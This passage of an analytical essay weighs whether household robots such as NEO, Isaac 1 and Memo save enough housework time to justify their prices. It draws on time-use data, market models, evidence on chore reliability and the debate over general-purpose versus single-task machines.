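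The survey records one main activity at a time, so a washing machine that runs while its owner cooks adds nothing to laundry time. That is right for this purpose, because a robot can't save time that nobody was spending. But folding clothes in front of the television may be recorded as watching television. The diaries also have a gap from September 30 to November 11, 2025, because of a federal government shutdown, but housework probably varies too little over the year for that to matter much.

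### How many hours a robot has to save

If an hour is worth $19, a robot that saves one hour a week saves $988 worth of time a year. A $20,000 NEO that lasts five years and costs nothing to run has to save about 4 hours a week to break even. On the same assumptions, Isaac 1, at $7,999, has to save about 1.6 hours, and the $1,688 A3 only about 20 minutes. The table shows how these break-even times change when one assumption changes at a time.

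| Robot | Five-year life, no running cost | Payback in 2.5 years | Running cost of $1,000 a year | Hour worth $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO, $20,000 | 4.0 hours a week | 8.1 hours | 5.1 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Isaac 1, $7,999 | 1.6 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.6 hours | 46 minutes |
| A3, $1,688 | 21 minutes | 41 minutes | 1 hour 21 minutes | 10 minutes |

For two average adults, NEO would have to take over nearly all the laundry and kitchen cleanup to break even over five years. To break even in 2.5 years, it would have to do almost 90% of the laundry, kitchen cleanup and interior cleaning. For someone who lives alone and does an average amount of housework, it would have to do the same share of those chores to break even over five years.

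A buyer who wants to recover the price in 2.5 years from a machine that lasts five is asking for a return of nearly 29% a year. That is high, but the five-year life is a guess. Nobody has owned one of these robots that long, and the maker may go out of business sooner. If NEO lasted three years, it would have to save 6.7 hours a week.

The $1,000 running cost is only an illustration. It adds the same hour a week to the time every robot must save, which is proportionally the largest increase for the cheapest. The A3's requirement almost quadruples, while NEO's goes up by a quarter, so a cheap robot also needs low running costs.

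Income has a large effect too. Goldszmidt and colleagues found higher values of time in cities with higher wages, though they compared only a few cities. For a household that values its time at $40 an hour, NEO needs to save less than half as much time to break even as it does for a typical household.

### A model of the American market

*What is a household robot worth?* extends this calculation to the whole country. It starts from the average American's two hours a day of household activities, or about 28 hours a week per household. It values an hour at $19 for a household on the median income of about $80,000 and adjusts that value for higher and lower incomes. On that basis, a $20,000 robot that saves two hours a week would eventually sell in the tens of millions.

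The author doesn't believe that number and lowers it in three steps. People with very high incomes would hire a cleaner before they paid hundreds of dollars to avoid an hour of vacuuming, so the model caps the value of an hour at $40. It also requires the robot to pay for itself within 2.5 years. Finally, it applies a take rate, the share of qualifying households that buy. The author suggests 35% for a robot that does little and has easy substitutes. The base case is 60%, a little below the 68% of homes that have a dishwasher, and the ceiling is close to the 90% that have a microwave. The take rate rises along an S-shaped curve as the robot saves more time.

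Raising the price of a robot that saves ten hours a week from $10,000 to $20,000 would reduce the number of buyers by only a third. A "pick and place" robot, which picks things up and puts them where they belong, could save up to 5.5 hours a week, and 60 million households could find it worth $10,000. The author concludes that there is plenty of demand for a robot that works, and that the obstacle is what the robots can do.

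Sixty million is almost half of all American households and about nine times the 6.5 million that Altman Solon's survey implies would pay $10,000 or more. Surveys can understate demand, but a gap that wide is a reason to examine the assumptions.

The 28 hours include gardening, paying bills and walking the dog. Five hours a week is 18% of them, but more than half of the 9.5 hours spent on cleaning, laundry, kitchen cleanup and putting things away. The 5.5 hours for pick-and-place work also look high. Kitchen cleanup and putting things away take two adults only 2.5 hours a week, so the rest would have to come from cooking or from tidying that the survey counts as cleaning.

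The take rates are the weakest part of the model. Matic, a premium robot vacuum, costs $1,245 and saves perhaps an hour a week, the author estimates, so it pays for itself in about 15 months if an hour is worth $19. Cheaper robot vacuums pay for themselves faster. By the model's test, most households with floors to clean should qualify, yet only 13% of homes have a robot vacuum after about 20 years. The take rate for the most successful home robot so far therefore looks closer to 13% than to 35%. At 13%, a general-purpose robot would sell to at most 17 million households, and only if every household in the country qualified. That would still be a big business, but it is far short of 60 million.

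The author partly explains the robot vacuum's record by noting that many people who would pay to avoid vacuuming already have a cleaner who does it along with everything else. Dishwashers and microwaves are poor comparisons because they don't face that competition, and also because many dishwashers come with the home and a microwave costs about as much as a week's groceries.

The author gives no source for the $40 an hour that a cleaner costs, and prices vary a good deal between cities and between agencies and self-employed cleaners. The figure matters most at the top of the market, because at that rate and with a 2.5-year payback, nobody would pay more than $10,400 for a robot that saves two hours a week. At $30 an hour, which Tau Robotics charges for its remote-controlled housekeeper, the limit falls to $7,800, just under the price of Isaac 1.

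Some households would use a robot to replace a cleaner rather than their own work. A cleaner who comes for three hours a week at $40 an hour costs $6,240 a year, so a $20,000 robot that made those visits unnecessary would pay for itself in a little over three years. But nobody promises that NEO or Isaac 1 will scrub a bathroom, so their buyers would probably keep the cleaner.

The cap makes less sense for small daily jobs. Hardly anybody can hire a cleaner to do ten minutes of dishes every evening, because the trip would take longer than the work. A rich household might pay more than $40 an hour for a robot to do that. This supports the author's view that frequent pick-and-place jobs are a better market than floors.

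### Hours that count for less

Time spent managing a robot quickly reduces the hours it saves. Suppose NEO did all the laundry and kitchen cleanup for two adults, about 4.5 hours a week. It has to save about 4 hours a week to break even over five years, so the owners could spend less than four minutes a day on it. If an hour is worth $27, they could spend about 14 minutes a day. The newsletter's author also expects owners to have to manage their robots, because someone has to tell a robot whose room a sweater belongs in. If a pick-and-place robot saved two hours a week instead of 5.5, the author thinks many people would still pay $5,000. For a typical household, that price is almost exactly the most those savings would justify with a 2.5-year payback.

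Supervising a robot for an hour doesn't always use up a full hour of a person's time. Someone who reads in the next room while the robot folds shirts loses very little time, unless they often have to stop and help it.

The value of a saved hour also depends on the chore, because it includes how much the person dislikes the work as well as what they could do with the time instead. Food preparation is worth $7,700 a year in the table above, but it came last in Ray and colleagues' ranking of what people want automated. For someone who likes cooking, saving an hour of it may be worth nothing. Kitchen cleanup came second, so saving that time is probably worth more than the $2,100 in the table.

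Critics of this kind of calculation also point out that most people can't sell the time they save. An office worker who gains 20 minutes in the evening earns nothing extra. The Lyft experiments largely avoid this problem, because customers gave up money for shorter waits whether or not they could have earned anything in those minutes. But they gave up only a few cents or dollars at a time. NEO costs a quarter of the median household's yearly income before tax, and the time it saves won't help pay for it. A household that borrowed the $20,000 at 8% interest would need NEO to save about 5.1 hours a week over five years, instead of 4, to justify the purchase.

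The people who do the most housework often don't have the most money or the least free time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that people aged 65 and over spent 2.7 hours a day on household activities, compared with 43 minutes for teenagers aged 15 to 19. Among adults living with children, those without jobs spent 3.1 hours and those with jobs spent 1.7. People aged 75 and over have 7.4 hours of leisure a day, and an extra hour may not be worth $19 to them. They may care much more about avoiding the bending, lifting and carrying, which the formula leaves out. An older person who can no longer do the laundry saves no time when a robot does it, but may value the robot the most.

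### Whether household machines save time at all

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that household appliances had mostly failed to reduce the hours women spent on housework. In *Less Work For Mother?*, published in Invention & Technology, she pointed out that full-time American housewives did 50 to 60 hours of housework a week in the early twentieth century and still did in 1980, when most of them had a washing machine and a vacuum cleaner.

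Laundry is her clearest example. The work became much less exhausting, but the average time spent on it went from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 hours in 1964. Many families had paid a laundress or a commercial laundry, and when they bought a washing machine the housewife took over the work. People also began to change their shirts, sheets and underwear more often. By the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had.

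Vacuum cleaners arrived as domestic servants were disappearing, so in richer homes the wife started to do work that a maid had done. Poorer families moved to larger homes with more carpet, and cleaned their carpets every week, while earlier generations had taken theirs outside and beaten them twice a year.

In the early 2000s, Bittman, Rice and Wajcman compared the appliances households owned with how they used their time, and their results suggested that households with more equipment did more housework. Jonathan Gershuny, a sociologist who studies time use, replied in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004) that they had confused differences between households with change over time. A family with four children, for example, is more likely to own a dryer and does more laundry, but the extra laundry comes from having more children.

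The long-run evidence now mostly supports Gershuny on the chores that machines do. *Housework now takes much less time*, which he published with Teresa Harms in 2016, covers 85 years of rural American women's time use, starting with diaries that women kept for the US Department of Agriculture. Time spent on cooking and cleaning kept falling, though more childcare and shopping offset part of the drop. Most of the change came from similar women behaving differently rather than from changes in women's families and jobs, and Gershuny and Harms attribute this partly to labor-saving technology. *45-Year Trends in Women’s Use of Time and Household Management Energy Expenditure* found that American women's household work fell by 12 hours a week between 1965 and 2010, while their screen time rose by 8.3 hours.

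Machines explain only part of the fall in women's housework, because men also took on more of it. Economist Writing Every Day's *Women Have Always Worked More Than Men* calculates that women's weekly hours of work at home fell by almost 22 between 1900 and 2023. Men's paid work fell by about 16 hours a week but their total work fell by only about 3, which implies that they do roughly 13 hours more at home than they used to.

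Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, finds that much of the disagreement comes from what people count as housework. Cooking, dishwashing and laundry clearly took women less time over the twentieth century. But when the economist Valerie Ramey included shopping, household finances and care for children and the elderly, she found that the average person did about two hours more a week by the end of the century. Time spent on laundry did eventually fall, including after Cowan wrote about it. American women averaged 1.8 hours a week on it in 2025, compared with 6.2 hours in 1964, though the 2025 figure covers all women and the 1964 figure may describe a group with more washing to do.

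Home robots are meant for the chores whose hours did fall, so a working robot should save its owner some time. It will save less than an hour for each hour it runs, because owners will probably ask for more cleaning than they did themselves. If a robot washes the kitchen floor every day in a home where the owner washed it once a week, it saves the owner one wash a week. The other six washes are worth something, but less than the time and trouble of doing them, or the owner would already have done them.

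## Which chores can robots do now, and how reliably?

A robot saves its owner time only on the chores it can finish by itself. For the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed six household chores in February. They judged each one by whichever robot did it best, whatever its shape, and counted only work that robots did without a person at the controls. They used five grades:

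- Early research stage: robots have done only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have individual skills, but with severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have most of the necessary skills and are reasonably reliable in a controlled setting.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the job in the real world, in a limited area or on a limited scale.
- Production deployment: robots do the job commercially and are worth the money.

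No household chore received a grade above "validated in lab". Warehouse robots that pick up items of different weights and fragility received the top grade, with reliability above 99%, but a company can design a warehouse around its robots.

| Chore | Grade, February 2026 | What robots had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Folded towels, T-shirts and jeans | Commercial use on mixed clothing |
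| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put away clothes and toys, made beds | Reliable success on the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loaded a dishwasher, wiped counters, cleaned a greasy pan | One robot that does the whole job |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Carried a bag out of a building, dropped one in an outdoor bin | Taking the bag out of its bin and closing it |
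| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Poured water from a can, partly onto the leaves and the floor | Accuracy, and unfamiliar plants |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Grilled meat, made an omelet and a peanut butter sandwich | Pasta, salad, and learning new recipes |

A household can't buy one robot that does every chore on this list, because different companies' robots did different chores. Some of the best results came from Physical Intelligence, which develops robot software and doesn't sell a home robot. The list also leaves out mopping floors and scrubbing bathrooms, the chores Li and colleagues found people most wanted a robot to do.

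### Napkins, T-shirts and jeans

A robot's success at laundry depends heavily on the type of clothing. Physical Intelligence reported that its robot succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items like jeans. At those rates, if the robot folded twelve T-shirts and four pairs of jeans, its owner would have to redo one or two items on average.

DYNA Robotics had the highest success rate, 99.4%. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help and got about five wrong. At a commercial laundry, DYNA's technology folded over 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. But napkins and towels are flat and all alike, and no company had sold a robot that could handle a family's mixed clothing.

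The napkin-folding robot was also slow. Rivière and Denain put its speed at roughly 60% of a human's, but it folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds. Most people can fold a napkin in much less than a minute.

### How small errors add up

A robot that succeeds at each step of a chore 95% of the time will often fail at the whole chore if it has many steps. If every step has to work and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. A robot would complete a ten-step chore about 60% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time, about 90% of the time at 99% per step, and about 99% of the time at 99.9% per step.

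Clearing up after a family dinner can easily involve thirty objects. A robot that handles each one correctly 95% of the time would clear the table without a mistake on about one evening in five. At 99%, it would do so on about three evenings in four.

Rivière and Denain think a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would open a large consumer market, even priced at about $20,000. Reaching 90% on a ten-step chore requires about 99% reliability on each step.

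The calculation assumes that the robot gets only one attempt at each step. If it notices each failure and tries once more with the same odds, a step's success rate rises from 95% to 99.75%, and all ten steps succeed 97.5% of the time. In this example, noticing and retrying failures helps more than cutting the failure rate from 5% to 1%. Physical Intelligence's bedroom-tidying robot often fails on its first try, but tidying still shared the highest household grade with laundry because a dropped sock does no harm and the robot can try again.

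Rivière and Denain say cooking is so hard for robots partly because retrying can't fix a broken glass or burnt onions. They also cite the differences between kitchens and the danger when something goes badly wrong. Mistakes matter much less in folding, because a robot that misfolds one shirt can go on to the next, and each error wastes a few seconds of the owner's time.

### Why a new home is the main obstacle

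Most of these robots learn a task by copying a person who guides them through it by remote control hundreds of times. The roboticist Benjie Holson said in an interview for Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that a robot trained this way might fail at a different table, with different lighting and a different sock. He thinks each step toward more general ability takes about ten times as much data, so collecting it takes weeks or months instead of days.

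Rivière and Denain point out that nobody wants to retrain a robot after buying new pans or a different duvet. They say the main bottleneck is transfer, a robot's ability to do a learned chore somewhere new, and advise readers not to assume a robot can do this unless a company has shown it.

Laundry and tidying got the best grades partly because Physical Intelligence had shown that skills learned in some homes can partly carry over to others. One of its models, trained on data from about 104 homes, did nearly as well in homes it had never seen as a comparison model trained in those homes. A later model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. But a robot may also face situations that nobody had tested, such as a nearly full dishwasher, food dried onto a plate, or an appliance with unfamiliar buttons.

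Simulation might provide the variety more cheaply. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, trained its MolmoBot models entirely on data generated in simulation. On two kinds of real robot, the models could pick up and place unfamiliar objects and open drawers, cabinets and doors in new surroundings. Most household chores include some of these movements, but putting dishes away requires much more than opening a cabinet.

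Robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index, an annual review of the field (reported in Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*). That figure depends on which tasks the test includes and how strictly testers score them, so one robot could still fold T-shirts almost perfectly.

Independent tests are rare because they are expensive. Someone has to own the robot and put the room back in order after each attempt. RoboArena, a community-run service, tries to reduce the cost by having volunteers compare robot models in pairs and turning the results into chess-style ratings, as *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains. But some of the volunteer teams didn't complete all the comparisons they were given, which *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* discusses as a form of benchmark hacking.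 Most available success rates therefore come from the robot companies themselves.

### Memo's laundry tests

The biggest advance since February is in folding laundry. In July, Sunday tested a new model, ACT-2, on its wheeled robot Memo. The robot worked in homes it had never seen, using the same software in each, without extra training or remote control. humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry "solved"* (2026) reports that it folded 778 of 785 garments successfully, or 99.1%. The median fold took 2 minutes 13 seconds. People rated the folds 4.72 out of 5 on average.

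Sunday made the test fairly hard. Some trousers were inside out, some clothes started in a pile on the floor, and the sizes ranged from baby clothes to 8XL shirts. The researchers also knocked garments to the ground while Memo was folding them, and the robot picked them up and kept folding.

Memo failed with three of 312 T-shirts, two of 54 pairs of leggings, one of 85 pairs of pants and one of 19 blouses. The success rates for the rarer garments are imprecise, since one more failed blouse would have lowered that rate from 95% to 89%. The overall rate is more precise. Memo failed seven times in 785 attempts, so its true success rate under these conditions is probably between 98.2% and 99.6%, well above the 95% that Physical Intelligence reported for T-shirts and shorts. However, the two companies may have had different standards for a good fold, and Sunday chose the homes and did the scoring.

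To train ACT-2, Sunday first paid more than 2,000 people in about 500 homes to do chores while wearing special gloves that cost roughly $200 a pair, which gave the model a wide range of examples. Engineers then improved its folding until it reached 99% in the lab, and found that the improvement carried over to unfamiliar homes. Sunday also claims that a single additional example can teach the model a new behavior that works elsewhere. That would contradict Holson's rule of ten times the data, but laundry is the only chore for which the company has published such evidence. In November 2025, Sunday's previous model cleared dining tables in several Airbnb rentals where it had not been trained, which shows that transfer is possible for another chore but not how often it works.

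Sunday put Memo in 20 homes that were new to the robot this fall, with families from its waiting list, and published the results on December 4. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that Memo folded 1,860 garments in 121 sessions over several weeks. It ran without a human operator for 99.8% of its working time, interventions lasted less than three minutes on average, and the hardware never failed.

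At July's median speed, folding 1,860 garments would take about 69 hours, and 0.2% of that is about eight minutes, so operators probably stepped in only a handful of times. The 99.8% is the share of working time without intervention, not a success rate, because a robot can fold a shirt badly without anyone stepping in. Even so, folding laundry now seems to meet Epoch AI's definition of a pilot deployment.

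The trial also shows how little time folding takes. Families gave Memo an average of 93 garments each. If a person needs half a minute to fold a garment, Memo saved each family about 47 minutes over the whole trial. A $20,000 NEO would have to save about four hours every week to justify its price. Memo only folded, and people commenting on the results asked whether it could also iron, make beds or collect the clothes.

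### Robots with a person at the controls

No other home robot has comparable results, and remote operators still do much of the work in the best-known cases. A year after the *Wall Street Journal* test in which an operator did all of NEO's tasks, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a virtual reality headset. 1X has yet to confirm a delivery to a private customer, so there are no reviews from people who have lived with the robot.

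NEO's new hands can put Lego bricks together, unzip a jacket and open a bag of snacks (Ulanoff, 2026, *Neo robot hands breakthrough can build LEGOs, unzip jackets*). This is good evidence of what the hands can do, but doing the same tasks without help in an unfamiliar kitchen depends on the software, and 1X hasn't published success rates for that.

Weave's Isaac 1 needs remote help to fold trousers. In the month Weave launched it, Memo folded 84 of 85 pairs without help, so Isaac 1's difficulty seems to come from its software or grippers rather than from the chore.

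Tau Robotics' humanoid housekeeper works by remote control too. A reporter who tried it for MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) was aware that the robot was streaming its every move to people a few miles away. Tau sets a low price because it wants the recordings as training data. The reporter's experience shows that a humanoid's body can clean an apartment when a person controls it, and that hardware is not what prevents these robots from doing many chores.

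Other makers list chores without publishing results. In October, ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) reported a maker's claim that its new robot could load washing machines, fold towels and chop vegetables. Chopping vegetables would be progress, because the best cooking robot in Epoch AI's review used ingredients that people had already cut. But a company can film a task once after many failures, so a list of abilities doesn't show how often the robot succeeds.

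### Why slow work matters less at home

Robots take between two and ten times as long as people to do household chores. The average session in Memo's trial was about 15 garments, which would take Memo 34 minutes at its July speed and a person perhaps eight. The difference hardly matters if the owner is at work or asleep. Rivière and Denain think a robot that works while its owner is out could take five times as long as a person without losing its value.

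A slow robot in a factory can hold up later steps, and it must produce enough to pay for itself. It can partly make up for its slowness by working 20 hours a day. A home robot doesn't have 20 hours of chores to do each day, so it can work slowly.

Battery life limits this, however. NEO runs for about four hours on a charge, according to Merritt, so if it took ten times as long as a person, it would do only 24 minutes' worth of human work per charge. Isaac 1 runs for eight hours and then needs two to recharge, 凤凰网 reports, so at the same speed it would do 48 minutes' worth.

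Slowness is also a problem when someone is waiting for the result, as with dinner, or when a remote operator does the work and the company pays for every extra minute.

### Do robots need a sense of touch?

Robots have done best at chores that need little sense of touch, and researchers disagree about how much they can do without it. Rodney Brooks, whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum, is the most prominent skeptic. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argued that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

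Humanoid companies hope to repeat the success of neural networks that learned speech recognition, image labeling and language from huge amounts of data. Brooks replies that engineers had carefully prepared the data in all three cases. Speech systems, for example, split the microphone signal into short frames and frequency bands before learning from it, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. People had spent a century learning to record and transmit sound and images, but nobody has done the same for touch. Figure and Tesla were training their robots on videos of people's hands, and Brooks thinks the videos leave out most of the information that hands use.

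A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes Roland Johansson's experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long.

The woman with numbed fingertips still lit the match in about half a minute, and a home robot can usually take that long. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that touch makes people faster than that they need it. But she could still feel with the rest of her hand and had lit matches before, so a robot that relies on cameras starts at a large disadvantage.

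Holson, who works with Brooks, used to be nearly as pessimistic. In September 2025 he proposed 15 challenges for humanoids, such as opening a door with a key and hanging up a dress shirt, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months, using cameras and no force sensors. Holson had thought that spreading peanut butter and turning a key would require force sensing. He now thinks a wrist camera can partly replace it, because the robot can judge how hard it is pressing by seeing the knife bend and the bread squash.

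Holson admitted that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers, and cut his estimate of the time until useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. But the robots weren't reliable. Rivière and Denain report an average success rate of about 52% across Holson's challenges. When using a key, the robot lined it up correctly without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned those particular locks.

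Folding laundry, even with 99% reliability, doesn't settle whether cameras are enough. Before the challenges, Holson had argued that folding towels and T-shirts is easy for robots because it needs no touch, little force and only one to three centimeters of precision, and Brooks quoted him with approval. A robot that reliably handles cutlery, buttons and glasses in homes it has never seen would be stronger evidence against Brooks. 1X has put touch sensors in NEO's new hands, so at least one maker seems to agree that cameras may not be enough.

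Optimists think reliability will follow from more data and better models. *What Would You Do if Labor Was Free?*, an essay on a robotics blog, argues that cheap robots already exist and that the remaining barrier is making them reliable at a wide range of tasks. It calls such reliability "practically guaranteed" if current trends continue. In August, experts told CBS News for *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that they expected wider adoption to take years.

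People usually cite self-driving cars as a warning against that confidence. Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but Holson couldn't buy a ride until 2024, a few years after the service opened to the public in Phoenix. Most of that time went into making the cars reliable, long after the first impressive videos.

The comparison with cars is too pessimistic for laundry. A driving mistake can kill someone, but a folding mistake leaves a T-shirt crumpled, so a company can put a folding robot in homes at 99% reliability and improve it there. Cars are a better guide to when robots will carry boiling water or work around small children. Legs add to the danger because a humanoid has to move quickly and forcefully to catch itself when it stumbles, and it falls over if it loses power. Holson prefers a wheeled base with arms and a head, which he thinks is much easier to make safe.

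## Does a home robot have to do many chores to be worth buying?

Even folding as reliable as Memo's saves a family little time. At half a minute a garment, a family that washes two 40-garment loads a week spends 40 minutes folding them. At $19 an hour, that time is worth about $660 a year. In February 2026 Weave Robotics launched Isaac 0, a machine that stands at a table and only folds laundry. It cost about $8,000, so even if it folded everything without help, this family would need about 12 years to get its money back.

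A maker can escape this problem by building a robot that does more or one that costs less.

### The case for many chores

One argument for a general-purpose robot is that the household pays for the hardware only once. A home with separate machines for folding, tidying and dishes would own three sets of cameras, motors and arms, each idle for most of the day. A single robot could use one set for all three jobs.

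Small jobs also become worth automating once the robot is there. Kyle Vogt, who runs the home robot startup The Bot Company, makes this point in Cheeky Pint's *The Bot Company founder and CEO Kyle Vogt on home robots*. He would pay nothing for a machine that only brought in packages or only carried dishes to the sink, but thinks a machine that did all such jobs would be extremely valuable.

A robot with several skills can also sell to households that want different things. Suppose one household would pay $3,000 for laundry and $1,000 for dishes, and another would pay the reverse. A company that sold two separate machines could charge $3,000 for each and sell one of each, for $6,000 in total. A company that sold a robot that did both chores could charge each household $4,000, for $8,000 in total.

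The weaker premise is that adding a chore costs the maker little because it needs only new software. Copying software to another robot costs almost nothing, but developing it can be expensive. If the software for one chore costs $10 million to develop, a company with a million robots in homes spends $10 per robot, while a company with 10,000 spends $1,000. A new company therefore has to pay for software for many chores before it has enough customers to spread the cost.

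New chores often need new hardware too. Sunday says Memo had only one arm when it learned its first task, arranging shoes, in December 2024. It now has two. Weave had to add a motorized base before its folding machine could tidy a living room. An arm that can lift only one kilogram can't carry a basket of wet washing, even with better software.

Weave's prices still support the breadth argument somewhat. Five months after Isaac 0, the company announced Isaac 1, which costs the same and also makes beds and clears clutter. New Atlas' *$8,000 robot is ready to take over all laundry and bed-making duties* presented this as a sign of how quickly the technology is developing. The unchanged price could also mean that Weave earns less on each Isaac 1, or loses more.

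A slow robot also runs out of hours if it is given enough chores. According to Asplund's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*, NEO takes roughly two minutes to fold a sweater and five minutes to load three dishes. If it takes ten times as long as a person, housework that takes a person five hours a week would keep it working for about seven hours a day, or nearly two battery charges.

### The case for one chore

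A machine that does one job can have a simpler and cheaper body, and its maker can perfect that job sooner. Vogt estimates that each extra "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much engineering work. A startup that divides its engineers among ten chores could easily end up with a robot that isn't quite reliable at any of them.

Mistakes are also cheaper to fix when a robot stays in one place. New Atlas reported at Isaac 0's launch that it folds T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops by itself but needs help with trousers, underwear and pillowcases. A remote worker steps in for five to ten seconds at a time. Five such corrections take less than a minute of the worker's time, while the robot needs 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load, according to Electronics360's *US company launches laundry-folding home robot with monthly subscription* (2026). One worker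 could in theory look after dozens of machines. *Stationary folding robot first*, from the investment research firm Sacra, argues that a robot that stays in one place fails in repetitive ways, which keeps this kind of help affordable. An operator who takes over a robot in a kitchen first has to work out what is going on.

The skeptics' blog The NESS (2025) also suggests building home robots for one task or a few, in whatever shape suits the task. As support, it cites the Roomba robot vacuum, which does only one thing but works.

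A robot with more skills can make a single-purpose machine unnecessary. Sacra's *Weave's laundry lead under threat* points out that a household with a general robot that folds well enough has no reason to buy a dedicated folder, even a better one. Smartphones made pocket cameras unnecessary in the same way. Washing machines and dishwashers are less likely to be replaced, because they wash faster and more cheaply than robot hands could. A general robot is more likely to load and unload them.

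Isaac 0 doesn't seem to be widely used. Weave said that its machines had folded laundry for more than 2,000 hours in their first five months and were handling over 1,000 pounds a week. That is roughly 100 hours of work and 100 ten-pound loads a week, about as much laundry as a few dozen families produce, and some of the machines were in businesses. New Atlas also thought the figures were low, though either a shortage of machines or a shortage of buyers could explain them.

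### Adding chores one at a time

How many chores a robot has to do to be worth buying depends mostly on its price. The table below adds four chores in turn for a household of two adults. It assumes that cleaning floors saves an hour a week, as *What is a household robot worth?* estimated for a premium robot vacuum. Picking things up saves another hour, and dishes and laundry save an hour and a half each, about two-thirds of the time that two average adults spend on them. The table also assumes, as before, that an hour is worth $19, the robot lasts five years and running it costs nothing.

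| Chores the robot does | Net hours saved a week | Value over five years | Gain or loss at $2,000 | Gain or loss at $8,000 | Gain or loss at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floors | 1.0 | $4,940 | +$2,940 | −$3,060 | −$15,060 |
| Floors and picking up | 2.0 | $9,880 | +$7,880 | +$1,880 | −$10,120 |
| Floors, picking up and dishes | 3.5 | $17,290 | +$15,290 | +$9,290 | −$2,710 |
| Floors, picking up, dishes and laundry | 5.0 | $24,700 | +$22,700 | +$16,700 | +$4,700 |

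A $2,000 robot is worth buying even if it only does the floors. An $8,000 robot has to pick things up as well, and a $20,000 robot has to do all four chores. If the household wants its money back in two and a half years, the $8,000 robot has to do three chores, and the $20,000 robot isn't worth buying even if it does all four. Running costs of $1,000 a year would also eliminate the $20,000 robot's gain.

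These results overstate the case for a general robot, because the household could buy a robot vacuum instead. A $400 vacuum that saves the same hour leaves the household $4,540 better off over five years, so a general robot has to beat that figure rather than just break even. To do so, the $2,000 robot also needs to pick things up, and the $8,000 robot needs to do the dishes. The $20,000 robot does all four chores but leaves the household only $160 better off than the vacuum would.

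The table assumes that a robot at any price can do any number of chores, but cheaper robots will probably do fewer. Roborock, a Chinese maker of robot vacuums, already sells one with an arm for $1,899, but the arm can move only objects of up to 300 grams, according to Sacra's *The Bot Company*. That limits it to things like socks and small toys, so it would save much less than the full hour of picking up.

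A $20,000 robot has to save about 2.4 more hours every week than an $8,000 one to justify the extra $12,000. Legs and fingers are therefore worth paying for only if they save that much time on chores that wheels and claws can't do. A family with stairs may have enough of these chores, but a couple in a one-floor apartment probably doesn't.

### Households that already pay a cleaner

For households that do their own housework, each chore a robot takes over saves some time. A household with a cleaner faces the bundling problem, because it may save no money until the robot can do nearly everything the cleaner does.

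Asplund puts the price of a human housekeeper at $180 to $240 a week. Suppose a cleaner charges $200 for a weekly visit and spends an hour each on the floors, the kitchen, the bedrooms and the bathrooms. A robot that does the floors, or even the floors, kitchen and bedrooms, saves this household nothing, because the cleaner still comes and charges the same. The household can cancel the visits and save $10,400 a year only once the robot can also scrub the bathrooms.

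A household can usually cut back on its cleaner without dropping the service. It could switch to visits every other week and save $5,200 a year, or pay for shorter visits, although many cleaners won't travel for an hour's work. A $20,000 robot would pay for itself in just under two years if it replaced the cleaner completely, and in almost four if it halved the visits. NEO and Isaac 1 can't reach the two-year figure because they don't clean bathrooms. That figure also depends on the robot cleaning as well as a person, and Asplund notes that the comparison with a housekeeper only works as the robot gets close to that standard.

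Small daily jobs avoid the bundling problem because a weekly cleaner doesn't do them. If a robot saved a household two and a half hours a week by doing the dishes and picking up, that time would be worth $5,200 a year at $40 an hour. An $8,000 robot would pay for itself in about a year and a half, and the household could keep its cleaner.

Companies that rent out a robot by the visit also face the bundling problem. Gatsby, a San Francisco startup, sends a humanoid to clean an apartment for a flat $150, while human cleaning services in the city charge $150 to $300, according to its founder, Frishberg. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* describes a visit in which the robot worked alone for about three hours. Gatsby lists dishes, floors, surfaces, beds and laundry among the jobs it covers. A customer who still needs a person to clean the bathroom would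 pay twice, which could easily wipe out the saving.

Tau Robotics hopes to avoid this by finding different customers. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, is aiming partly at people who have rarely or never hired a cleaner, according to humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco*. Because these customers have no cleaner to replace, even a half-cleaned apartment is an improvement for them.

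### Earlier machines that did too little

People often cite two laundry-folding machines, Laundroid and FoldiMate, as proof that households don't want single-purpose robots. GReverse's *Meet Weave Isaac 0* (2026) reports that their makers spent millions, showed prototypes on stage and disappeared without delivering a working product.

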